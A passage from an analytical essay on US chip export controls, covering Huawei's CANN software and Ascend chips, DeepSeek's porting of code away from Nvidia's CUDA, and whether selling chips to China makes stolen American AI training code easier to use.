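McMahon reports that Huawei has been developing CANN since at least 2019, when the United States put the company on its trade blacklist. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help rewrite their CUDA-based training code for CANN, much as Nvidia once worked with scientists to bring their programs to CUDA. It also supports ONNX, an open format that lets companies train a model on Nvidia chips and run it on Ascend, though this does little to help anyone reuse stolen training code.

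The chip shortage also leads more developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips. In February 2025, an intern at a Chinese company wrote that interns could use only the Ascend 910B because computing power was scarce. The intern had struggled to find bug fixes online, so published a list of problems and solutions to help other developers. McMahon expects such posts to become a shared resource over time, so that using the chips out of necessity may "harden into habit". One reader of the intern's post thought CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, would not be mature until 2027.

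Allen made a similar prediction in April 2025. He thought moving all of DeepSeek's work from CUDA to CANN would take several years, but that DeepSeek's popularity among programmers could give CANN the momentum it lacked. Seventeen months later, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its code projects. One of them was TileLang, so kernels written in that tile language now have a way to run on Ascend. DeepSeek and Huawei may also be working together on hardware. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future AI chips. If those chips suit DeepSeek's methods better, they would probably also suit stolen code that uses similar methods.

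The Soviet Union copied IBM's design so that it could run IBM's programs, but Huawei built a different platform and has to adapt existing programs to it. Once this work is published, the United States cannot undo it by changing the rules. A thief in 2030 would benefit from the adapters and libraries that Chinese companies wrote in 2025 because of the controls.

This objection is strongest for future thefts, because a secret stolen today may be out of date before porting becomes easy. It is also unclear how much the controls have contributed to progress in porting. AMD, Google and Amazon have commercial reasons to move code away from CUDA, Nvidia has its own tile language, and AI agents have made it easier to write kernels for every chip.

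### Selling chips to keep developers on CUDA

Nvidia argues that the United States should let it sell to China so that Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA and American technology remains the standard. Otherwise, it says, they will build up a Chinese platform that could later compete with Nvidia around the world. The US government used similar reasoning for the January 2026 rule. In BIS's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

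Supporters of this argument do not mention that if Chinese laboratories stay on CUDA, code stolen from an American laboratory that uses Nvidia GPUs will run on their chips with little or no porting. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved include AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. If nearly all of them were H200s, they would roughly double the Nvidia computing power in China, and each would train models much faster than an H20.

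A shared platform also helps American laboratories, which can run DeepSeek's published CUDA libraries on their own GPUs. But they could get that benefit from any code DeepSeek published for Nvidia chips, even if Chinese companies could not buy new ones.

Nvidia's argument also depends on China wanting to buy the chips. By January 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any.

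These are American accounts of Chinese policy. Lohn infers from the lack of purchases that the Chinese leadership wants to build up domestic chip makers even if this causes temporary shortages. He suggests that it may also fear relying on foreign technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. If he is right, part of the move away from Nvidia is due to Chinese policy and would continue even if the United States lifted its controls. The controls would then be less responsible for both the protection of code and the growth of CANN.

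Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China by then. Even if it never resumes, the Nvidia chips already in China can run CUDA code until they wear out.
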